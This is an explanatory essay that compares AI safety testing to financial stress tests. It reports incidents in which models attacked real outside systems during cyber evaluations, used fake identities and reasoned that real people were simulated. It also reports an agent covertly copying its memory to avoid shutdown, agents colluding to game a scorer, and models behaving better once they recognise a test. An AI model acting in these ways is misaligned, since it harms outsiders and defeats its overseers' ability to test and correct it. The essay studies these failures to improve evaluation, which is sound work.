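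The 55% also depends on how the testers found the scenario. Lynch and colleagues searched deliberately for failures and revised their scenarios while testing particular models. They developed the training scenario mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a low rate for another model may only mean that they never found a version that would make it misbehave. With only twenty runs, a model that never misbehaved could still have a failure rate of up to 14% in that scenario, by the same 95% standard as for a fund's clean record.

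Good behavior in a staged crisis also doesn't guarantee good behavior in a real one, since the staging may be unrealistic or the model may recognize it as a test. In earlier staged crises, described in Anthropic's 2025 report *Agentic misalignment*, a Claude model misbehaved more when it said the situation was real than when it said it was in a test.

When Anthropic published that report, it had seen no evidence of such behavior in real use. By summer 2026, Lynch and colleagues could cite a real case in which an AI agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project. They wrote a scenario inspired by it, in which the operator told an agent to shut down gracefully. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro first copied its memory files to a public website. When the operator told it to remove the copy, it removed a visible request for help and secretly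 made another copy elsewhere.

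## Models that recognize tests or are trained to pass them

The assets in a bank's stress test cannot react to the test. A put costs its seller the same amount at a given index level, whether the crash is real or part of a regulator's scenario. The bank's executives can react, for instance by moving money before the test into assets whose losses the scenario understates. But a regulator with a full list of the assets can work out the losses without asking the executives.

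A language model may detect from a test's wording, invented names or conveniently placed files that it is being evaluated. Researchers usually call this evaluation awareness. If the model then behaves better than it would in real use, a record with no failures shows only how it behaves in tests. Volkswagen similarly sold millions of diesel cars whose software recognized the official emissions test and fully controlled pollution only while the test lasted.

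When a test exposes a fault, the developer can train the model further until it passes. This training may remove the fault itself or only the sign of it that the test detects.

### How often models can tell

Williams and colleagues, who described OpenAI's method of replaying old conversations with a new model, also measured how recognizable different tests are. A detector labeled 98.9% to 100% of runs on traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of conversations from real use. The rate for replayed conversations was close to the rate for real ones.

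If a model could tell tests from real use as well as this detector, and behaved well only when it classified a conversation as a test, it would behave well in about 99 of 100 traditional test runs and misbehave in about 95 of 100 real conversations. It would misbehave almost as often in replayed conversations as in real use, so the developer would notice before release.

Replays rarely include crises, so testers have to invent them, and a model could come to associate crises with tests. Suppose that for every real order to stop an urgent repair, developers stage 10,000 in tests. A model that classified every such order as a test would be right 10,000 times out of 10,001 and wrong only in the real emergency.

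A detector can find clues that a model may miss while busy with a task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, studied this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*. They gave models simulated cybersecurity challenges that were really tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in its written reasoning in only 2% of runs. When asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time.

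### Whether recognition changes behavior

Recognizing a test matters only if the model acts on it. A model that believes it is in a simulation may do things it would not do to real people, so the test overstates the danger. But if the model suspects that someone is checking its conduct, it may behave better than usual, and the test then understates the danger. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore measured the two kinds of recognition separately.

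In Anthropic's 2025 report on staged crises, a Claude model misbehaved more when it wrote that the situation was real, which suggests that recognizing a test affects behavior. But the report compared runs by what the model happened to write, and those runs may have differed in other ways. A better experiment would keep the scenario fixed and change only whether the model recognizes it as a test.

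Researchers with access to a model's internals can suppress the activations that distinguish texts that look like tests from similar texts that look real. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and reported in the model's 2025 system card that misbehavior became more common in some tests, so some of the model's good conduct had depended on recognizing that it was being tested.

However, the steering may suppress more than the model's recognition of tests, and strong enough steering can disturb its behavior for unrelated reasons. Researchers can check for the second problem by steering equally hard in random directions and seeing whether misbehavior rises as much.

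### Real systems mistaken for simulations

Models can also mistake a real situation for a test. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outsiders' computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. In each evaluation, the model was asked to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target and told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access.

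| Model | What happened | How its reasoning described the target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's live database | Simulated |
| An internal research model | Broke into the systems of unrelated organizations, then stopped | Part of a replica of the internet, until it recognized a real company |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with a name like the fictional target's, copied user data and deleted records | Real, but part of the exercise |
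| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Not yet analyzed in depth |

Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and disclosed them in July. In August it discovered that the search had missed some evaluations with internet access, and among these it found the fourth incident, from January. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

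An investor has no comparable record of a manager's every step and stated reason. But the models' stated reasons misled Anthropic at first. In July it said the models apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. In September it withdrew this explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed.

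For the September assessment, Anthropic examined the three incidents from its July report in depth. It still relied mainly on reading the models' actions and explanations, but it also questioned the models and reran parts of the transcripts with altered evidence. For Mythos 5, it showed separate copies of the model each result the original had received, one at a time and without the preceding context. The copies classified 79% of the results as probable signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly described only 1% that way. It had treated 72% as part of the simulation and did not address whether the system was real for the other 27%.

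Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the malicious software, it acknowledged this possibility up to 88% of the time. About 180 actions later, this had fallen to around 15%, even though evidence that the internet was real had kept growing. The model acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time in a note it was told the operators would not read, compared with 13% otherwise.

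In a further experiment, Anthropic went back to the point where the model was about to commit to its plan and added evidence that the internet was real. The share of runs in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. That change made no clear difference to the model's behavior, and it still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of runs, as before.

Only an unambiguous statement that a live host was on the public internet stopped Mythos 5 from publishing the software by its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs. An explicit reminder of the limits of the exercise made it stop 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three more turns since the reminder. Anthropic suspects that the model's recent activity gave it a kind of momentum, which could also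 have biased its reading of new evidence.

Anthropic also looked for unstated doubts in the model's activations, using natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into sentences. The model's reasoning explicitly called the environment simulated at 234 actions, and at 44 of these the autoencoders' sentences indicated that it was real. Because the autoencoders can invent such sentences, Anthropic treats this only as weak evidence that the model's statements differed from its internal state.

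The internal research model appeared more cautious because it stopped when it recognized a real company. But when Anthropic replayed the transcript from that point, the model backed down within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If its decisions were closely related, it might have continued indefinitely. An observer who saw only the original run would have overestimated the model's restraint.

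### The UK institute's case

UK AISI found similar behavior when it gave seven models cybersecurity challenges on simulated networks in July 2026. To measure what the models could do, it had left internet access open and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, according to its *Incident Report*. In 10 of 122 runs, a model took unauthorized action against real people or organizations.

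Most of these runs involved Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports 9 such runs out of the model's 43, or 21%. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer, who had nothing to do with the exercise, to accept it. A human reviewer refused the code, and UK AISI found no evidence that the attempts had caused real harm.

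Some of the prompts contained errors that made the challenges appear impossible to solve within the rules. But Mythos 5 also went beyond the rules in some runs with correct instructions.

In its first report, AISI could not say when Mythos 5 understood that it was acting on the real world. Järviniemi and colleagues later found that the model had described the people it was targeting as "personas" and the maintainer as simulated. They examined whether the evidence justified this view and whether the view explained the attack.

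Long tasks produce more text than a model can process at once, so the model periodically summarizes its earlier work. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, removed language that wrongly called real people simulated, and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real outsider. They then let Mythos 5 continue its task with simulated tools in some runs and asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise in others.

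With about four additions, the model said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. With all 16 additions, it still continued the attack in 25 of 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

The reasons it gave for calling the maintainer simulated were often poor. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file showing that the project used an AI coding assistant, which is common among human developers. In 12%, it took dates in 2026 as a sign that the environment was synthetic, although the year was 2026. In 17%, it argued that a real exercise would never authorize an attack on an outsider, so the maintainer had to be part of the exercise. This assumed that the exercise had authorized the attack.

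Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability does not explain them. The researchers think the model engaged in motivated reasoning, tending to reach whichever conclusion let it continue its task.

The researchers do not claim to know what the model believed. Their evidence is largely its written reasoning and its answers to questions, which they could not verify. The results also depended on how the questions were worded. Six of seven models frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, the researchers found a clear gap between what the models said and what they did in only three.

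A model's statement that it is in a simulation is therefore a poor reason for testers to dismiss its misbehavior. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such misbehavior as important evidence anyway. They cite an OpenAI figure that models showed signs of believing they were in a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal deployment traffic, even though this was real use.

### Better scores from newer models

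To see how common the behavior was, Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. Each challenge specified a permitted target and began with a summary of failed attempts to reach it. They counted how often a model then tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Runs in which the model stated that its tools' results were fabricated | Main stated reason for not attacking |
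|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% | Outside the exercise, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% | Outside the exercise, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% | Outside the exercise, or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% | Outside the exercise, or harmful |
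| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% | Outside the exercise, or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 have the same perfect record in the table, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to be difficult. A more capable successor with the same inclinations might attack, and attack rates rose from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. Similarly, a fund that would sell crash insurance but can't find a broker willing to deal with it has a clean record only until it finds one.

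GPT-6 Astra's 32% is hard to interpret for a different reason. The model usually stated, correctly, that its command results were fabricated, so it might behave differently on the real internet. Even so, its instructions did not permit the attacks.

The Claude models released after Mythos 5 have much lower rates, but they also suspected far more often that the exercise was an alignment test, both in their reasoning and when asked. Järviniemi and colleagues read the transcripts from their reruns of the July incident and found that a model with this suspicion generally did not attack. The researchers therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests.

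XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) compares the two organizations' conclusions and notes that Anthropic thinks better training may explain at least part of it. Anthropic's September assessment reported that biased reasoning had generally decreased across its released models. Biased reasoning also decreased on an evaluation kept out of training when Anthropic added more alignment exercises to a model's training. This experiment is better evidence for the effect of training than a comparison of finished models, which differ in many ways.

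But in Anthropic's own reconstruction of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. In AISI's 100 challenges, the two newer models had rates of 1% and 0.3%. The scenarios differed, so the figures don't contradict each other, but a developer with only AISI's results would have expected a far lower rate in Anthropic's scenario. In the reconstruction, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what they would do in the real world.

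### Training a model until it passes

Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training contributed to Mythos 5's motivated reasoning. If training rewards completed tasks, it may favor a model that finds reasons to think a forbidden route is allowed. The same training would then produce both the flaw and the model's good scores, just as selling puts gives a fund both its steady returns and its exposure to rare, large losses. Anthropic found examples of biased reasoning in its training records, but they did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the training tasks did not directly reward such reasoning. Anthropic could not identify a single cause.

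A developer will want to correct a fault after a check finds it, whatever the fault's origin. Suppose 100 of a developer's 1,000 candidate models have a dangerous fault, and a check catches 80 of them without flagging any sound models. If the developer discards the 80, 920 models remain, and 20 of them (2.2%) are faulty.

Now suppose the developer instead retrains the 80 flagged models until they all pass. Half of them lose the fault, while the other half keep it but no longer show signs of it. All 1,000 models now pass, but 60 are faulty: the 20 that the check missed and the 40 in which retraining only hid the fault. Faulty models make up 6% of those that pass, nearly three times the share before.

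If c is the share of retrained models that lose only the visible sign, the faulty share of all passing models is

10% × (0.2 + 0.8c).

The result is 2% if every repair is genuine (c = 0), which is slightly better than discarding the flagged models. It rises to 10% if no repair is genuine (c = 1), in which case testing and retraining have achieved nothing. Retraining does worse than discarding once c exceeds about 2%.

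A developer may have only one finished model, which was expensive to train, rather than 1,000 to choose from. The percentages are then the probability that a model that passes is faulty. The developer also has a strong reason to retrain a model that fails instead of starting again, and a perfect result on the second attempt looks the same whether or not retraining fixed the fault.

The value c = 1/2 is only an illustration, but training can clearly remove the sign of a fault without removing the fault. For example, AuditBench deliberately trained its models to stop admitting to their hidden behaviors.

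A fund manager can similarly meet a risk limit while leaving the fund exposed to a large loss. Suppose investors require that a fund lose no more than 5% of its money in any of the best 95 months out of 100. The manager can sell insurance against an event that happens in 1 month out of 100, and the fund will meet the limit however large the eventual loss. But the manager has to think of this trade and choose to make it. Training can produce a model that passes a check but can still behave badly in cases the check misses, even if neither the developer nor the model intends this. This happens because training reinforces whatever changes help the model pass.

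### Training that carries over to other situations

How much a repair achieves depends on what the model learns from it. Anthropic's researchers studied this by testing models on fictional ethical dilemmas. In 2025, models from several companies had sometimes behaved very badly in such situations, for example by blackmailing engineers to avoid a shutdown.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared different kinds of training on older Claude models. Training on cases like those in the test improved the models' scores on it but not their results in separate audits, so a developer who looked only at the test would have thought the problem was solved.

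Other training carried over to situations very different from the training material. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to give good advice to people facing ethical dilemmas. The model's own misbehavior in the fictional dilemmas then fell to about zero, even though its training had concerned other people's choices. Training on stories about AI systems that behaved well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

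These results suggest that training on good advice and explanations teaches a model something more general than a list of correct responses to test cases. They also show why improvement on a test is more informative when the training looked nothing like the test. A model that learns to advise a worried employee and then refrains from blackmail in a staged crisis can't have done so by memorizing the crisis. Still, a score of about zero on one test does not rule out a rare failure elsewhere.

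In another experiment, Anthropic first trained each model on a different specification of the values it should have, then trained all the models on identical examples about preferences in cheese. The models generalized differently from these examples, and their political opinions and preferences in subjects such as art and transportation differed in line with their own specifications. A developer therefore needs to inspect more than the final training examples to predict what a model will do in unfamiliar situations.

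After the training stage on values, training on simple, single-exchange conversations could improve a model's behavior in complicated tests where it acted as an agent. The order and content of earlier training thus affected whether later corrective training improved behavior in different settings.

### Keeping some checks out of training

A developer can protect a check from this problem by keeping it out of training. The developer uses some checks to find and correct faults, and reserves others, called held-out checks, for measuring the result. Anthropic's test of biased reasoning was a held-out check, and the separate audits in *Teaching Claude Why* served the same purpose.

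In the earlier example, 60 of the 1,000 retrained models are still faulty. Suppose a held-out check also catches 80% of faulty models, even among those that no longer show the sign the first check relied on. If the developer discards the 48 it flags, 12 faulty models remain among 952, or about 1.3%.

The benefit disappears if both checks depend on the same sign of a fault. The first check missed 20 faulty models because they did not show the sign, and the other 40 lost it in retraining. A held-out check that looked for the same sign would pass all 60. Two sets of test questions can have this problem even if they share no questions, for instance if both rely on what a model says about itself. A check of a model's behavior and a check of its activations are less likely to fail together.

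The developer must also decide what to do with a model that fails a held-out check. If the developer retrains the 48 flagged models until they pass, and half of these repairs are again superficial, 36 of the 1,000 models (3.6%) will still be faulty, and no unused check will be left to find them. The alternatives are to discard the model or to return to an earlier stage of training, fix the apparent cause of the fault and test the new version on an unused check.

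A held-out check can lose value even if none of its questions enter the training data. Suppose a developer keeps producing new versions of a faulty model and stops when one passes the check. If the check catches each faulty version 80% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of five faulty versions passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. This is the same problem as choosing the best of many backtests. The developer can limit it by running the check rarely and recording every attempt.

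Models can also learn about tests from their training data. Researchers publish descriptions of their scenarios, and Anthropic has released the full transcript of the Mythos 5 incident so that others can study it. Later models trained on such material may recognize similar scenarios or learn which responses testers want. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses Claude Mythos Preview, includes a section on "contamination or 'Goodharting'". Contamination means that test material has entered training. Goodharting is named after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

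A model can recognize a test by its style even if the developer has kept that test secret. A held-out scenario about an obviously fictional company may, like the training scenarios, measure how well the model behaves when it thinks it is being observed. Held-out tests therefore need to resemble real use as well as be new to the model. For ordinary situations, replayed conversations come closest to this, provided the developer keeps some of them out of training.

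A held-out check also does not help with situations it does not include. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic judged its behavior roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's and better aligned than that of other developers' models. In AISI's later challenges, Mythos 5 attempted to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs and Opus 4.8 in 8%. The figure for Opus 4.8 might have been higher if it had not run out of space for its text in 153 of 200 runs, but the two models still behaved very differently in these situations.

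Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe. Its tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the rules. Anthropic has since added one and expects that other gaps remain.

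## Crises that nobody thought to simulate

Developers can test a model by replaying recorded conversations or staging imagined crises, but a real crisis may be one that nobody has recorded or imagined. Financial regulators have the same difficulty, and they have been writing crisis scenarios for much longer than AI developers have.

### Twenty-four passes before a collapse

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy or guarantee American home loans, so they bear the loss when borrowers default. By mid-2008 they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of mortgage debt. A 1992 law had created their supervisor, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight, and required it to set their capital by a stress test. Frame, Gerardi and Willen, in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, recount that prominent economists put the companies' risk of insolvency at "effectively zero" if they met the standard.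 By their reported figures, both companies met it in all 24 quarters it was in force, up to June 2008. That September the government declared them insolvent and took control. They eventually received $187.5 billion from the Treasury.

OFHEO had based its scenario on one of the worst regional episodes on record, the losses on loans made in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in 1983 and 1984. It assumed that house prices everywhere would follow the path they had taken in that part of the country over the following decade, falling 11% from peak to trough. In the actual bust, prices fell 18%. The scenario also had prices rising for the first ten quarters, when new mortgages become more likely to default.

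A harsher scenario would not have been enough, because OFHEO had estimated its model of borrowers' behavior from mortgages made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated it. Even when Frame and colleagues gave the model the true path of house prices and interest rates, it predicted at the end of 2007 that about 0.5% of loans would default within two years, when the true figure was about 2%. In data from before 2000, people who borrowed more than 90% of a house's value were about four times as likely to default as those who borrowed less than 60%, but by the end of 2008 they were 16 times as likely.

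Frame and colleagues also worked out how much warning a better test would have given. Even with OFHEO's mild scenario, an up-to-date model that included credit scores and other missing information would have revealed the shortage of capital a year earlier. If the test had also used the actual fall in house prices, it would have revealed the shortage at the end of 2006, almost two years before the collapse. An AI developer can avoid the error in the borrower model by running the actual AI model in the scenario instead of predicting its behavior from old data, but the scenario can still be too mild.

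OFHEO also tested only the mortgages that the companies already held, but they failed mainly because of loans made in 2007 and 2008. Regulators had considered including future loans, but decided that guessing their number and quality would not be worth the effort. A developer leaves a similar gap when it tests a model only with today's tools and customers later connect it to new ones.

Frame and colleagues don't conclude that a test is bad just because its scenario was milder than reality. Capital requirements strict enough for the companies to survive anything might have cost more than they saved. Similarly, an AI model that refused to act whenever a disaster was conceivable would be useless.

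### Which tests applied to Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank took large deposits from technology start-ups and their investors and put much of the money into bonds. Bonds lose value when interest rates rise, because new bonds pay more. A ten-year bond that pays $1.50 a year on $100 would sell for about $80 if market rates rose to 4%. A bank can hold the bond to maturity and get its $100 back, unless its depositors want their money sooner.

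On March 8, 2023, the bank announced that it was selling securities and wanted to raise capital. According to *Key Takeaways* from the Federal Reserve's review of the failure, depositors withdrew over $40 billion on March 9, and managers expected another $100 billion to leave on March 10. California's regulator closed the bank that day.

The bank had never taken the Federal Reserve's stress test. The Federal Reserve lists the requirements that did and did not apply to the bank and its parent company.

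| Requirement | When it applied |
|---|---|
| Stress test run by the company itself | Every year from 2014 to 2018, then no longer required |
| Stress test run by the Federal Reserve | Every two years, with the first due in 2024 |
| Capital plan, covering expected and stressful conditions | From January 2022 |
| Internal test of whether it could meet withdrawals | Every quarter from the third quarter of 2022 |
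| Standard minimum of liquid assets for a 30-day outflow | A reduced version, from the fourth quarter of 2023 |

Congress and the Federal Reserve eased the rules for banks of this size in 2018 and 2019. Under the old rules, the bank would have faced its first Federal Reserve test in 2020.

Taking the stress test might not have helped Silicon Valley Bank. The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* (2023) notes that the harshest scenario for 2022 had government bond rates falling to very low levels, whereas part of the bank's losses came from rising rates. The Federal Reserve could have included rising rates, since its *Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test Publications* describe scenarios with 28 variables, six of them interest rates. But its *Additional Topics* mentions an internal risk report from 2021 that focused on the dangers of low rates and left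 both interest rate risk and liquidity risk off its list of top risks. The bank's managers had also protected its profits against falling rates and removed hedges against rising ones.

More scenarios would make such a gap less likely. The Federal Reserve added an exploratory one in 2023, but bankregblog, a newsletter on bank regulation, noted that it covered only the trading books of the largest and most complex banks.

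Silicon Valley Bank failed its own liquidity stress tests, which did apply to its situation, and then changed its assumptions to reduce the measured risk. Its supervisors had found weaknesses in its liquidity planning by November 2021. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* describes how they let strong financial results and the absence of losses offset their concerns about the bank's management, even though they had information about what lay behind that track record. The Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) recommends guidance for supervisors on assessing future risks as well as financial indicators.

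### When reactions make the crisis

Rising rates weakened the bank, but its depositors' reactions brought it down in two days. Economists call this endogenous risk, which comes from how the participants in a system respond to events and to one another.

Suppose a bank owes its depositors $100 million and owns bonds that will pay $100 million if it waits, but only $80 million if it sells them today. If the depositors wait, they all get their money back, but if they all try to withdraw today, the first 80% get paid in full and the rest get nothing. A depositor who expects the others to withdraw should therefore try to withdraw before them, even if she thinks the bank would be sound without a run. The bank can survive or fail with the same bonds, depending on what its depositors expect each other to do.

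*Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) describes financial firms as pursuing profit on perhaps 999 days out of 1,000 and survival on the remaining day. On that day they hoard cash and sell whatever they can, so data from the other 999 days contain little information about it. Firms don't tell regulators in advance how they will react, and probably don't know. Data on crises are scarce because a typical developed country has a systemic crisis in only one year out of 43, and each crisis differs in its details.

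They also call it almost axiomatic that crises happen where the authorities are not looking, since the authorities would otherwise have acted. The same applies to a developer that fixes every failure it finds. The remaining failures will be concentrated in situations it never tested, so its test results become less representative of the danger as it improves the model.

As a partial remedy, Danielsson and Uthemann propose that regulators send hypothetical shocks to the AI systems that banks use, collect their planned reactions, report the combined result back to them and repeat. They expect firms to try to game the exercise, for example by warning of a crisis unless the central bank steps in. A developer can do better with its own models by putting thousands of copies into one simulated world and watching how they react to one another, instead of relying on their predictions of their own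 behavior. But the simulation still needs substitutes for people and other companies' models.

### New permissions and many copies

A model's situation can change even if its weights do not. If customers can connect it to any of 20 tools, there are 190 pairs of tools and more than a million combinations. A developer could test every pair but not every combination. Conversations from last year also contain no examples of a tool that came out this year. The developer may also be mistaken about what it has permitted. In the four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September, the instructions described an exercise without internet access, but the models could access the internet.

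Using many copies of one model adds another problem, because they may all make the same mistake, whereas human employees make different ones. Suppose a company runs a thousand copies, and each fails on one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, about one copy fails each day, and more than ten fail together on only about one day in 100 million. If all the copies respond to the same trigger, none fail on 999 days out of 1,000, and all of them fail on the other day. The average failure rate is the same in both cases, but a company that can cope with ten failures a day is safe only if the failures are independent.

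A shared trigger also makes a clean record less informative. If a model holds ten million conversations a day for 100 days without a failure, the developer has a billion trials, which put an upper bound on the failure rate of about three in a billion conversations. For a trigger that reaches every copy on the same day, such as a widespread power cut, the developer has only 100 trials, and the upper bound is 3% a day.

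Finance has a version of this problem too. Danielsson and Uthemann expect firms that buy data and AI from the same few suppliers to see risks the same way and miss the same ones.

### Waymo's cars in the dark

In December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the streets and added to the traffic jams. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that they typically proceed after receiving remote advice, but this time they just stopped. Waymo had not yet explained why they stayed stopped for so long.

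According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars could handle dark traffic lights and crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But they sometimes request confirmation before crossing, and with so many signals out at once, the requests formed a backlog and some cars had to wait for an answer. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution, and they had worked in smaller outages.

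A good rule can fail suddenly as the load grows. Suppose 20 people can each answer one car's request a minute. An outage that produces 10 requests a minute causes hardly any delay. One that produces 30 adds 10 unanswered requests every minute, so after an hour 600 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait half an hour. Every car is following its instructions, so testing a single car would reveal nothing wrong.

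Stanford CIS, a center for the study of technology and law, observed that some of the stalled robotaxis were then blocking others, so someone might have to move particular cars first. Moving cars in a particular order is hard for a system that treats each car as independent.

Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional outages, so they can cross dark intersections more decisively. The harm here was a traffic jam, and driving software differs from a language model. But developers also want AI agents to check with a person before a risky step. If an internet failure made every agent ask at the same time, the precaution could halt their work.

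This crisis was a familiar event on a larger scale, so it did not take much imagination. A developer can look for similar crises by taking situations its system already handles and making them ten or a hundred times bigger.

### Agents that were supposed to work alone

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, using several models, on a test of hacking skills called ExploitGym. About 700 of them ended up attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) identifies several circumstances that nobody had intended.

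OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Some of the tasks were impossible because the flaws they involved could not be exploited, and the test's creators had not been able to tell. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks.

The agents then divided up the work. Some ran experiments that risked failing their own task to learn something useful to the others, and one agent handed out about a tenth of all the assignments during its active periods. Together they reached results that none could have reached alone. They also shared a belief that the scoring system would check how they had obtained their answers, but as far as METR understands, OpenAI had not implemented such a check. The attack grew out of projects to get around the check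 they expected, and its main purpose seems to have been to learn how the scoring worked.

METR had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, and its data omit a small part of the activity. The main facts still show why a result for one agent may not carry over to a group. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a one-in-1,000 chance of discovering a forbidden shortcut. If they can't communicate, about one agent on average will have it. If they can, there is a 70% chance that all 1,200 will have it, because only one needs to find it and tell the rest.

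Testing one agent at a time would not have revealed this, nor would testing a thousand agents in an environment that actually isolated them.

### Looking for the cause instead of the crisis

An investor who learns that a fund sells puts does not have to predict what will cause the next crash, because a war, a pandemic or a bank failure would ruin the fund in much the same way. The economist Kupiec (2023) made a similar point to the US Senate about Silicon Valley Bank, arguing that its ordinary reports to regulators made its weakness obvious without any stress test results. By early March 2023, those reports showed that the bank was probably insolvent at market prices and in danger of a serious run.

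An AI developer's best reply is also that it does not need to foresee a crisis if it can find the cause of the bad behavior in ordinary conditions. A model that would lock out its operators during an urgent repair might have a general habit of finishing tasks no matter what. If so, the habit could show up in hundreds of routine situations. For example, the model might ignore a request to stop editing a document.

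A deceptive model is harder to catch because it has harmful aims but behaves well whenever it thinks it is being tested. The Alignment Research Center argues that even this model will occasionally mistake a test for a real opportunity and act on its aims. A benign model has no such aims, and the center considers catastrophic actions too complex for a model to take by chance. The deceptive model is therefore more likely to fail in tests, even if both probabilities are tiny.

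Let ε be the chance that the deceptive model mistakes a test for a real opportunity, and a the chance that it then acts. Its probability of failing the test is

ε × a.

If ε is one in a billion and a is one half, the deceptive model fails one test in two billion. If a benign model fails one in a quadrillion, the deceptive one is 500,000 times more likely to fail. Testers could still tell them apart using an estimate that was wrong by a factor of 1,000, and they would not need to know what the deceptive model was waiting for.

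The center applies the same idea to an imaginary vault in which an AI system guards a diamond. Its designers have no examples of skillful camera tampering to train it on, but even a skillful thief might get caught once in a trillion attempts. If the designers could estimate the probability of detectable tampering and train the system to reduce that probability, the vault might also become safer against tampering they cannot detect.

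Current models do misjudge their situations. Claude Mythos 5, for example, described real targets as simulated, although the argument needs models to make the opposite mistake and take simulations for reality. Measurement is the larger difficulty. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in two billion tests, a tester would have to run six billion. The reply therefore depends on estimating the probability without seeing a failure, which the center cannot yet do for a real language model. The reply also fails if the model waits for a signal that testers cannot produce, because ε is then zero.

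### Failures without a bad motive

The center's argument concerns models that do harm on purpose. It is weaker for honest mistakes, because some disasters can be caused without complex behavior. A benign model would not design a doomsday device by accident, since that takes a long series of correct steps, but it could delete a hospital's records with a single command. If a benign model has a one-in-a-million chance of doing that by mistake, the one-in-two-billion contribution from deception would be negligible by comparison.

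Part of the disagreement is about definitions. The center calls a behavior catastrophic only if it must never occur, so it classes a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian as undesirable but not catastrophic. Most honest mistakes also belong in that lesser category, but they can add up to a catastrophe if every copy of a model makes the same one at the same time.

Honest mistakes have causes that ordinary tests can reveal, such as false beliefs or overconfidence. A developer can ask a model questions with known answers, count the errors, and check whether separate copies make the same ones, which gives some indication of how the copies would fail together. These tests can't show how much damage the errors would do in a situation the developer has not considered.

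When a failure comes from the interaction between participants, you may find nothing to correct in any one of them. Danielsson and Uthemann attribute the record one-day stock market crash of October 19, 1987, to algorithmic trading. A program that sells when prices fall can be a sensible way to protect one investor, but when many investors use such programs, each sale lowers the price and sets off further sales.

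The same is true of a Waymo car that asks for confirmation. The backlog formed because requests exceeded the capacity to answer them. Someone who examined the whole fleet could have calculated this danger in advance, but choosing how many dark traffic signals to assume would still have required them to imagine a large outage.

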